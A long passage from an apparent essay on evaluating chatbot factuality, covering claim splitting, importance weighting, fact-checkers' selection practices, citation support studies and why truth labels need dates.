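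Nieminen and Sankari later sampled 66 PolitiFact checks at random from each year between 2007 and 2019, 858 in all. In 279 of them (33%), PolitiFact had put several claims under one rating, and in 92 (11%) it had checked something they considered uncheckable. They agreed closely on which statements contained several claims (alpha 0.92) but less well on which were uncheckable (0.70). Sometimes they agreed that a statement was uncheckable but disagreed about why. One reviewer of their article questioned the Russia example, because fact-checkers often make reasoned judgements without an agreed measure.

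Uscinski and Butler were right about combined statements and predictions, and agreement between outlets does not answer their objections. In 2012, PolitiFact rated Mitt Romney's statement that Pakistan would soon overtake Britain in nuclear warheads "Mostly True" because experts thought it plausible. The statement would still have been a forecast if a second outlet had given it the same rating. These objections are reasons to rate statements differently, but Amazeen was right that they don't justify giving up fact-checking. About nine in ten of the statements were checkable even by Nieminen and Sankari's strict test, and a fact-checker can split a combined statement into separate claims.

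Causal claims are harder to judge. Some can be checked, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer, but economists may disagree for decades about whether one president's policies caused a recession. Lucas Graves, who watched fact-checkers at work for *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017), argues that in unsettled situations they rely more on whether the facts fit together than on a simple match between a statement and the world. That is a sensible way to approach a causal claim, though it often won't produce a clear answer.

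### Splitting an answer into claims

People who grade model answers avoid the problem of combined statements by splitting the text first. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Suppose a chatbot writes: "PolitiFact began in 2007 and won a Pulitzer Prize two years later. If an article contains a serious mistake, its editors meet again to reconsider the rating. It is the best fact-checker in America."

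1. The grader splits the text into sentences, and each sentence into single assertions. The first sentence becomes "PolitiFact began in 2007" and "won a Pulitzer Prize two years later".
2. The grader replaces pronouns and other references with names, so "its editors" becomes "PolitiFact's editors". Words like "also" and "other" need the same care. Wang and colleagues rewrite "Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms" to state that the 15 do not include Canada.
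3. The grader restores dates, places and conditions. "Two years later" becomes "in 2009". The claim about the editors has to keep the words about a serious mistake. If it shrank to "PolitiFact's editors meet again to reconsider ratings", it would make an exception sound routine, and a rater could fairly mark it false even though the chatbot had written something true.
4. The grader drops whatever evidence cannot settle, which here is the opinion that PolitiFact is the best.

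That leaves three claims, all of them true, and a rater can judge each one without seeing the original answer.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 94 ChatGPT answers. They split the answers' 311 sentences into 678 claims and dropped only 17 as opinions or non-claims. They had deliberately chosen answers full of facts, so a grader working on ordinary chatbot conversations would probably drop more. Annotating a 120-word answer by hand, without special software, took about an hour and a half from start to finish.

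### From FActScore to longer passages

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces how automatic splitting developed. FActScore (2023) made the approach popular by splitting biographies into claims and checking them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) used Google Search to cover other subjects. It also added steps after splitting to rewrite each claim so that it stood alone and to remove claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) prompted the model to extract only verifiable claims from the start, and included the surrounding sentences for context.

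All three methods work through an answer one sentence at a time. Wan and colleagues examined SAFE's output for one 19-sentence answer about kinds of knowledge and counted 39 problems among 57 claims. Some claims were too vague to check, such as "The implications are significant". Others were near-duplicates, such as the claims that a priori knowledge "is justified using reason" and that it "is based on pure reason". SAFE's relevance check also removed the definition of a priori knowledge, which was central to the answer.

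In Wan and colleagues' own method, FaStfact, a model extracts verifiable claims from a long passage or the whole answer in a single step. If an uncheckable claim gets through, the model that looks at the evidence can remove it later. They compared the methods on 400 answers that people had also annotated. The human annotations gave an average score of 0.79 out of 1.

| Method | How it makes claims | Average gap from the human claim count | Average score |
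|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's approach with Google Search added | Splits each sentence | 21.3 | 0.92 |
| SAFE | Splits each sentence, then rewrites and filters the claims | 14.3 | 0.96 |
| VeriScore | Extracts verifiable claims from each sentence, with context | 7.3 | 0.90 |
| FaStfact | Extracts verifiable claims from longer passages | 3.4 | 0.78 |

The comparison probably favors FaStfact, because the annotators seem to have made their lists by correcting FaStfact's claims, which would bring the human count closer to FaStfact's. The methods also use different evidence, so splitting explains only part of the gap in scores. Still, when Wan and colleagues varied only the passage length, FaStfact came closest to the human count with passages of at least 28 sentences, which for many answers is the whole text. A model given one sentence at a time cannot detect that the sentence repeats a point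 from an earlier one.

### Quotations, "most states" and causes

A sentence that reports someone's claim needs more care than the four steps suggest, because a grader has to check both whether the person said it and whether it is true. Suppose a chatbot writes that Trump said in February 2026 that the crime rate was at its lowest since 1900. Trump did say so, but PolitiFact rates the statement Half True. A grader who checked only the crime rate would blame the chatbot for Trump's claim, while one who checked only the attribution would let a chatbot repeat any falsehood that a politician had once uttered. It seems fair to record both verdicts, and to count the verdict on the claim's truth against the answer if the chatbot endorses the claim ("as Trump pointed out") but not if it goes on to correct it.

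The claim "Most states say that schools must notify parents" is ambiguous in two ways. "Say" could refer to a law, an official guideline or a governor's speech, and "most" could mean most of all states or most of those with a rule. If 20 American states require notification, 5 forbid it and 25 have no rule, the claim is true of states with a rule but false of all states. The grader should work out the intended meaning from the rest of the chatbot's answer and write it into the claim. If the answer gives no clue, the claim is too vague to rate.

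Splitting can also hide a claim about causes. "The city lowered its speed limit in March, and road deaths fell as a result" contains three claims: the limit went down, deaths fell, and the first caused the second. Splitting at "and" can produce only the first two, which may both be true, and lose the one most likely to be wrong. The same problem occurs in an example from Wang and colleagues, who suggest that a grader could split "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king" into a claim about the monarchy and a claim about the king. Both claims were true while Elizabeth II was queen. But "as such" was wrong even then, because a constitutional monarchy can have a king, and checking the two claims separately would miss that mistake.

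A chatbot can also imply a cause without stating one, by putting two true claims side by side. Checking the claims separately will not catch this, because both are true.

### People and models split the same text differently

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, tested whether detailed instructions make people and models split text the same way. They wrote guidelines for handling pronouns, conditions and sentences joined by "and", revised them several times, and then split 13 German documents about public services by hand. Two people worked independently on three of those documents. Seven language models split 800 documents using the same guidelines.

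Agreement still varied widely, whether the comparison was between two people, two models, or a person and a model. Annotators differed most over how finely to split sentences containing "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every claim it applied to. The models often merged separate facts or left conditions out, which is a serious mistake in a document about who can receive a public service.

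Three documents are very few for comparing people, and the models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Newer ones may well follow the guidelines more closely. But a better model would not remove the trade-off Schmidt and colleagues describe between keeping a claim short and making it understandable on its own. Someone still has to choose how much context each claim should include.

People also disagree about which of the resulting claims a grader should check. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) used software to split paragraphs by two chatbots on 50 scientific topics into claims. For 958 of these claims, two people with degrees in the relevant field judged whether the claim was "scientifically check-worthy". They agreed on 77% of them, but most of that agreement could be chance, and kappa, which corrects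 for chance, was only 0.29. Kappa was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics (0.43) and lowest in the arts and humanities (0.17).

Both annotators accepted "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size", and both rejected "Staff in hospitals are motivated to strive for excellence in patient care" as too vague. They split over "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which does not specify what the coatings are superior to. They also split over whether climate-induced migration "can create fertile ground for conflict", because one took "conflict" to mean any kind of conflict and the other found it too vague.

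Poor splitting may have caused some of the vagueness. One rejected claim was "These initiatives analyze decent work", where the software should have replaced "these initiatives" with a name. Better splitting would fix that claim but would not settle what counts as conflict.

### How the number of claims changes the score

Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in the sentence "The dog was brown and very tall". If the dog was brown but short, the share of true claims depends on how the grader splits the sentence.

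| Claims | True claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dog was brown and very tall | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| The dog was brown; the dog was very tall | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| There was a dog; it was brown; it was very tall | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The dog was brown ("very tall" dropped as too vague) | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The way a grader splits claims affects the scores of longer answers less, but it still matters. An answer with ten claims, eight of them true, scores 80%. If the grader splits four of the true claims in two, the score rises to 12/14, or 86%. If the grader instead splits each false claim into two false ones, the score falls to 8/12, or 67%.

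FActScore's basic score is this share of true claims, known as precision. A chatbot could get a perfect score by stating one safe fact, so SAFE also rewards answers for containing enough true claims. Its developers choose a target number of true claims, K, and calculate:

precision = true claims / all claims

recall = true claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

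With K set at 10, the original answer has a precision and a recall of 0.80, so it scores 0.80. After the grader splits the four true claims, precision rises to 0.86, recall to 1 and the score to 0.92, although the answer has not changed. The gain is twice as large as under the simpler rule. A chatbot that repeats true statements in different words would gain in the same way, unless the grader removes duplicates.

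Wan and colleagues replace K with the number of claims that human annotators find in each answer, and they lower recall equally for going over or under that number. If it is 10, then 8 and 12 true claims give the same recall, so splitting the answer into extra claims raises only precision. However, a person has to count the claims in every new answer.

Using the same software to split every model's text into claims helps, but the counts are still hard to compare. In Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar wrote paragraphs of almost the same average length, 189 and 185 words, but the software found an average of 20.5 claims in GPT-4o-mini's paragraphs and 25.8 in Sonar's. Sonar may have included more facts, or the software may have split its sentences more finely. Someone would have to read the claims to find out which.

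## Which claims to check and how much each should count

A grader who has split an answer into claims still has to decide whether they all matter equally. Newsrooms ignore most of what politicians say and may spend days checking a single sentence.

### How newsrooms choose

When choosing statements to check, PolitiFact asks whether they are significant and checkable, whether others may repeat them, and whether they may leave a misleading impression. Staff ignore obvious slips of the tongue and allow politicians some exaggeration. Another version of these questions, in PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, replaces the last question with whether the statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, which makes suspicion an explicit reason to check it.

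According to Snopes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff check whatever the most people are asking about or searching for, and try not to impose their own view of what is important. To judge this, they look at searches on the site, emails, social media posts and trending topics on Google. They also check satire, because readers ask whether it is true.

According to Ballotpedia, FactCheck.org looks for false claims with "national significance". The Washington Post's Fact Checker concentrates on the issues that matter most to voters. Full Fact (2025) prefers claims that reach many people, that speakers keep repeating, or that could do harm. For example, its staff have seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases. They admit that choosing claims is "not an exact science".

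Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, looked for a common pattern by interviewing 40 fact-checkers and analysing 3,154 debunking articles that more than 20 organisations in eight countries published in 2022. A claim normally had to meet three conditions before anyone would take it on:

- Checkability: it is the kind of statement that evidence could settle.
- Verifiability: the fact-checkers have the data and resources to settle it. A claim about what two ministers said in private may be checkable without being verifiable.
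- Virality: it has already spread widely enough that a fact-check won't simply introduce it to more people.

Outlets then chose among the claims that met these conditions based on reach, timeliness, relevance and the prominence of the people involved. Independent organisations paid particular attention to readers' requests, while global news agencies and the fact-checking desks of established media cared more about timeliness.

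Fact-checkers find some of these qualities much easier to measure than others. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) combines interviews with ten German and Austrian fact-checkers with an analysis of 9,189 claims linked from published fact-checks. It concludes that reach clearly affects which claims fact-checkers choose, because they can count likes and shares. In meetings, they also discuss how relevant a claim is to people's lives, but they have no number for that. Similarly, graders may be tempted to count all claims equally because counting claims is easier than judging their importance.

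### Ranking claims by possible harm

Some researchers have tried to make these judgements more systematic. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries. Possible harm, especially physical harm, was one of the fact-checkers' main concerns, but they mostly assessed it case by case and talked it over with colleagues.

The researchers responded with a questionnaire called FABLE, named after the five things it covers: social fragmentation, actionability (roughly, whether people could act on the claim), believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. They contrast a hoax about a celebrity's death with a false claim that some toxic seeds protect against COVID-19, which could lead someone to eat the seeds.

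In *Fact checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) proposes that checkers ask three questions in order. The first is whether the claim would give someone who believed it a substantively false understanding. If a report of an air crash names the wrong type of plane but correctly explains what happened and how many people died, the error is immaterial. A report that names the wrong winner of an election is substantively false.

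The checker then asks whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. A boycott needs thousands of believers to hurt a large company, but a single believer in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory attacked the Washington restaurant it was about. Finally, the checker asks whether the believers have the means and the motivation to act.

Cunliffe-Jones tested the model in 2024 with Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact. They examined 100 false claims, using a seven-question form to select claims and a 14-question form to assess them after checking. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, published by CAMRI, a media research institute at the University of Westminster, describes an independent study of the trial by two doctoral researchers. The researchers found that the short form helped fact-checkers filter out claims with little potential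 for harm, but that different people and organisations found it hard to apply the model consistently. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare the model's forecasts with what later happened. Until they do, the model is a sensible way to organise a discussion, but its ability to predict harm is unproven.

The question about a substantively false understanding is useful for grading chatbots because the grader can usually answer it from the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply. The other two questions are harder to apply because a developer rarely knows what a user will do with an answer.

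### What selection costs

Newsrooms choose which claims to check because they have few staff and want their work to benefit the public. Checking a random sample of a politician's sentences would mostly produce articles confirming things nobody doubted.

But the claims fact-checkers choose can't be used to estimate how often a speaker is wrong. PolitiFact, for example, looks for statements that may be misleading. It rated 513 of the 577 Trump statements in Markowitz and colleagues' data (89%) Half True or worse, but that isn't the share of everything Trump said that was inaccurate. The Washington Post's Trump database can't supply an error rate either, because it holds no true statements.

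Choosing which claims to check also leads to accusations of bias. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, counted 68 PolitiFact checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025 and called this partisan targeting. PolitiFact says it chooses from both parties "without keeping count", but more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time, so an impartial newsroom following this policy could have produced the same lopsided count as a biased one.

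FactCheck.org addresses part of this problem by spending equal time reviewing Republicans' and Democrats' statements from the same venues, according to *Our Process*. This makes the search more even, but the number of articles about each party can still differ. FactCheck.org's Eugene Kiely told RJI, a journalism institute in Missouri, that the outlet probably wrote more about Democratic advertisements in 2010 because Democrats were making more extravagant claims.

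### Which questions to test

Anyone who tests a chatbot also has to choose what to check, starting with which questions to ask. One approach is to use falsehoods that are already circulating. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on 10 false claims about topics in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

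To interpret that figure, it helps to know how the chatbots were prompted. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes giving each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims. One prompt comes from an innocent user who wants to know the facts, one from a user who assumes the claim is true, and one from a "malign actor" who is trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts label each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as misinformation.

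An average of 28% could mean that chatbots misled all three kinds of user equally often, or that they gave the malign actor what it wanted 84% of the time and never misled the other two. Both problems are worth fixing, but an ordinary user would care much more about the first.

NPR left out the malign actor when it ran its own test with NewsGuard, using answers collected in July 2026. It asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

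NPR counted an answer as debunking a false claim only if it challenged the claim at the start, accurately analysed the premise or its source, and reached the right conclusion. That standard seems reasonable because readers may not get to the end. Meta AI attributed one false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph.

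NPR also put the questions to search engines. Ordinary search results failed to challenge the false stories more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above the results. This comparison is more informative than any single failure rate because NPR gave them all the same questions. It is still a little uneven, since Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of them.

Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. Google is right that nobody should apply NPR's failure rate to everyday searches. But rare questions can matter a great deal during a war or an election, and a sample of ordinary questions is a poor way to study them. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerned a false story in circulation, and a chatbot repeated the story 28% of the time. Fixing every one of those failures would lower the chatbot's overall error rate by only 0.028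 percentage points.

A sample of ordinary questions is better for estimating how often users get wrong answers. It also accounts for reach, because common questions appear in it more often. The virality condition that newsrooms use has no close equivalent for a single chatbot reply, which may have only one reader. But a model that gets a common question wrong can mislead many people in separate conversations.

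Developers can combine the two approaches the way pollsters study small groups. They might include 100 questions about circulating falsehoods in a test of 1,000, enough to study those failures properly. If such questions make up 0.1% of real use, their results should be given a weight of 0.1% in the overall error rate, not 10%. Developers can publish the failure rate for the 100 questions separately.

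### Giving the main claim more weight

Suppose a user asks who owns PolitiFact. A chatbot replies that the Tampa Bay Times does, then adds nine correct claims about PolitiFact's history and ratings. The newspaper transferred ownership to the Poynter Institute in 2018, so the chatbot answered the user's question incorrectly. Its response still scores 0.90 if every claim counts equally.

An importance weight is a number saying how much an error in one claim counts towards the score of the whole answer. The score becomes:

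weighted score = total weight of the true claims / total weight of all the claims

If the main claim has a weight of 5 and each side remark has a weight of 1, the total weight is 14 and the chatbot scores 9/14, or 0.64. The table compares this answer with two others that give the right owner.

| Errors in the answer | All claims weigh 1 | Main claim weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim wrong | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
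| One side remark wrong | 9/10 = 0.90 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| Three side remarks wrong | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/14 = 0.79 |

With equal weights, the answer with the wrong owner ties with the second answer and beats the third. It comes last when the claim about the owner gets the larger weight, which is what most users would want.

Weighting also makes padding less rewarding but doesn't eliminate the problem. If the chatbot added ten more correct remarks to the answer with the wrong owner, its unweighted score would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and its weighted score from 0.64 to 0.79. A developer who wants to remove the benefit of padding can report separately whether the main claim is right. NPR's test took much the same approach, with reviewers judging the gist of each answer rather than checking every sentence.

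### Altering one important fact

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much common scores change when an answer gets its most important fact wrong. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions from six existing collections. The model then made two altered copies of each answer, removing the most important information from one and falsifying it in the other. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for instance, the falsified copy replaced Apache with Sioux.

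GPT-4o also split the answers into claims and labelled each claim's importance to the question as vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether the claim was true. The researchers compared FActScore with measures based only on vital information. These are the results for questions with one specific answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims that are true (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
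| Share of vital claims that are true | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one vital claim wrong | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Share of vital points from the reference documents that the answer covers | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and the score for vital claims by 24. The number of claims explains most of the difference. The original answers contained about 22 claims on average, of which about 4 were vital. One extra error lowers a score based on 22 claims by less than 5 points and a score based on 4 claims by about 25.

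Removing the key fact from an answer didn't lower its FActScore, because an omission leaves no false statement to find. To catch omissions, the grader needs a separate list of points that a good answer should include. Wanner and colleagues made such lists from reference documents, and coverage of the vital points fell by about half when the key fact was missing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also assigns different levels of importance to the facts an answer should contain.

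Weighting helped much less with open-ended requests such as "tell me about George Washington". Falsifying a fact lowered the score for vital claims from 82.7% to 75.4%, and FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so each vital claim still had little effect on the score. Wanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether a person's birthplace matters more in a biography than their occupation.

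I would be cautious about the strictest measure, which fails an answer if any vital claim is wrong.

It caught nearly 90% of the falsified answers but also failed 45% of the originals. Some of those originals will have contained real mistakes, while others may have included true statements that the reference documents didn't support. The test is also somewhat circular, because the same model chose which fact to falsify and which claims to call vital. People might have chosen differently.

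Wanner and colleagues leave open how large the weights should be. They tried lowering the weight steadily from the most important claim to the least, but thought this assumed too much, since several claims may matter equally. *MAD-Fact* (2025) proposes having several strong models answer the same question and giving more weight to claims that appear in more of their answers. This is easy to automate, but it measures how often a claim appears, and the most important part of a medical answer could be a warning that most of the models omit.

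### Major and minor errors in system cards

Some developers already report serious errors separately in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 in August 2025. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, a fall of 26%. The number of answers with at least one major factual error fell by 44%.

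OpenAI used both measures again for GPT-5.2, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, the share of incorrect claims fell by almost half, from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with a major error fell by about a third, from 8.8% to 5.8%. Major errors therefore fell more slowly than errors in general, whereas in the earlier comparison they fell faster. A reader who saw only one of the measures would misjudge how much the model had improved.

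In a September 2026 card, Anthropic describes how its Mythos 5.1 model did on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and groups the responses as correct, incorrect or declined. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Mythos Preview got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. These results don't need a separate category for minor errors, because the answer to a short question with one correct answer has no side remarks to weigh. But they can't show how often a long answer gets its main point wrong.

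Readers need to know how a developer defines "major" to interpret its figure for major errors, because a narrower definition would lower the figure without any improvement in the model. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. Developers should publish their definition, with examples of errors that count as major and errors that don't.

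### Whether people agree on what matters

One objection to weighting claims is that their importance is a matter of opinion. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) calls check-worthiness, or how much a claim deserves checking, "multi-faceted, subjective, and even personal". Abu Ahmad and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which scientific claims were worth checking.

Measuring agreement is difficult too. For *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three annotators labelled parliamentary speeches and sometimes disagreed about how many claims a sentence contained. The researchers therefore measured agreement on 65 sentences where all three had identified the same claims, which probably left out some of the hardest cases.

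People seem to agree much more about which claims matter within a particular answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three sets of labels for 50 claims matched on importance for 96% of the claims and on truth for 94%. The sample is small and the figures don't correct for chance agreement, but they suggest that importance isn't hopelessly subjective.

The difference probably comes from what the annotators had to decide. People can reasonably disagree about whether a claim deserves a journalist's time, because that depends on what the public needs. Whether it answers the user's question is a narrower question. Almost anyone can see that the owner's name is the main claim in a reply to "who owns PolitiFact?" Open-ended requests are harder, so a rubric could give all claims equal weight when the request has no clear main point. Raters should also assign the weights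 before they check the facts. Otherwise, they may judge a claim important because they found a mistake in it.

Raters don't need to agree on an exact weight either. In the PolitiFact example, the answer with three wrong side remarks ranks above the answer with the wrong owner whenever the main claim's weight exceeds 3. A rater who prefers a weight of 5 and one who prefers 10 would give the two answers different scores but rank them the same way. Publishing the unweighted score as well lets readers see how much the weights affect the result.

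A claim's importance depends on the harm it could cause as well as its relevance to the question. For example, a chatbot asked when aspirin first went on sale might give the right year but add a dangerously high dose for children. The dose would get a weight of 1 because it is a side remark, yet a parent might act on it. Fact-checkers using their harm frameworks would check that claim first. A rubric can give it similar priority by adding weight to any claim that could seriously hurt someone who acted on it, even if the user never asked about it.

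## What counts as evidence, and as of what date

Two graders can agree on what a claim means and how much it matters but give it different verdicts. One may trust a newspaper's account of a law while the other reads the law, or one may check in March and the other in June. A rubric therefore needs a date for the verdict and rules about which sources count.

### Newsroom rules of evidence

Fact-checkers prefer the original document because every retelling can introduce a mistake. A news report that relied on the Iowa Senate advertisement, for example, would have repeated its error about the state law.

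Fact-checkers also look for sources that are independent of each other. IFCN's rule of using more than one named source achieves little if the second source copied the first. If forty news sites reprint one agency report, a checker who reads all forty has consulted only one source. Checkers can avoid this by tracing each report back to whoever saw the event or the document, and counting those people instead.

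Counting the pages that support a claim is especially risky for chatbots that search the web, because someone can publish the same falsehood on many sites. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on 100 claims taken from fact-checks. In answers about the war in Ukraine, they found around 130 citations of disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

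Checkers also ask whether a source is in a position to know. A company knows when it released a drug, but it has a motive to exaggerate how well the drug works, so a clinical trial is better evidence of the drug's effectiveness. Checkers assess an unfamiliar website by reading what others have written about it, which is called lateral reading. PolitiFact relies on interviews conducted on the record, which let readers see who is speaking and judge whether that person would know.

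Checkers record what they relied on, as PolitiFact does in its published source lists. IFCN allows less detail when naming a source would put that person in danger. Raters of chatbot answers have an extra reason to save the page, the passage and the date, because if two raters disagree, these records show whether they read the same evidence differently or found different evidence.

### Answers that come with quotations

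When a magazine writer footnotes each statement in a draft, the checker doesn't have to search for the sources. AI developers have trained models to supply sources for raters in a similar way.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, and the software saved each passage with the page's title and site. The model then wrote its answer from these passages.

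Raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers to the same question. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and chose the better answer. They didn't have to do their own research, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. Two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

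*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a Google DeepMind model. The software could force each quotation to match the web page word for word, so the model couldn't invent one. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and raters had to mark the answer unsupported if they needed any further information.

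GopherCite's best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 requests for explanations. Answers and Wikipedia passages chosen by people passed on 83.5% of the factual questions.

A quotation is quicker to check than a footnote, but it shows the checker less of the source. A magazine checker with the full transcript can see what the writer left out, while GopherCite's raters saw only the page title and the passage the model had picked.

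### Supported but false

A supported statement can still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, only 22.2% were both true and informative. The model GopherCite was built on scored 21.2% without any quotations, so supplying evidence hardly made the answers more truthful.

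When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and accurately quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Raters' comments suggested that they knew such answers weren't literally true. But few web pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the false answer is easier to support when a model must quote something. The researchers also give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher." To support that with quotations, a model would have to go through every president's career.

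WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Its raters considered whether sources were trustworthy, whereas GopherCite used whatever Google returned. That may have helped, but the two models differed in too many other ways to be sure. WebGPT still used some very poor sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought could make a wish come true.

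Selective citation is harder to notice than a bad source. A model might cite a real study and leave out several later ones that failed to reproduce its result. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method encouraged this because it rewarded the model for citing references that raters found convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence.

Both research teams suggested a remedy called debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim, much as the IFCN's code requires fact-checkers to do. More simply, raters could search for contrary evidence whenever an answer's main claim rests on a single quotation.

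### Citations in current systems

Many chatbots can now search the web at length and write a report with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the links produced by 14 models worked, whether the linked pages were on the right topic, and whether they supported the claims. An AI judge made the last two decisions.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. For GPT-5.4, 94% of the pages were relevant but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic can easily assume that it supports the claim.

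The researchers' last measure, which they call factual accuracy, checks whether the linked page supports a claim, so a true claim fails if the page doesn't mention it. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, which may have been unfair to some answers. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the AI judge's decisions by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

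As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from different pages as they collected more.

Developers also use citation checks in training, and some are lenient. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an AI judge first checks whether a sentence needs a citation, and gives it zero for coverage if it needs one and has none. A separate check counts a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, so a sentence that names the right company but gives the wrong profit figure could pass.

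When several AI agents write a report together, raters may judge whether its sentences are faithful to research notes supplied by other agents, as annotators did for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). This is a good way to catch mistakes introduced by the agent writing the report. But if a note misstates what a web page says, a sentence that copies the mistake will still be faithful to the note, so someone also has to compare the notes with the pages.

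People can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, even when they can read it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used software to screen 1,749 examples from 14 collections used to test automated fact-checkers, then read the 344 it flagged as doubtful. They judged 9.1% of the 1,749 to be ambiguous and 6.7% to have the wrong label. The true shares may be higher, because they didn't read the rest.

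In one ambiguous example, a rater had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In others, the answer depended on how much rounding was acceptable. Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the wrong labels moved one specialised checker from second to fifth among nine models. A rubric can prevent some of this ambiguity by stating how much background knowledge and rounding to allow.

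### Why a label needs a date

The truth of some claims depends on the date they refer to. The sentence "Joe Biden is the president of the United States" was true in 2023 and false in 2026. If a developer stores it with the label "true" and no date, nobody can tell whether the label is correct.

When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with old Reddit posts, they told raters to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. Under that rule, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all correct answers to a question about the current president. This avoided penalizing old posts for being out of date, but training on such labels would not teach a model to prefer the current president.

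Evidence can change even when the facts don't, which is why Snopes and PolitiFact could rate the DMX vaccine rumour differently three days apart. Raters therefore need to know both the date the claim is about and the cutoff date for the evidence they may use.

It usually makes sense to judge a chatbot's answer by what was true when it replied. If a company replaces its chief executive in July, a rater working in August shouldn't mark down an answer from May that named the previous one. But a developer who uses that rating for training in November could reward an outdated answer. Putting the date in the question avoids this, as does rechecking claims likely to have changed.

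### JSFactCheckBench

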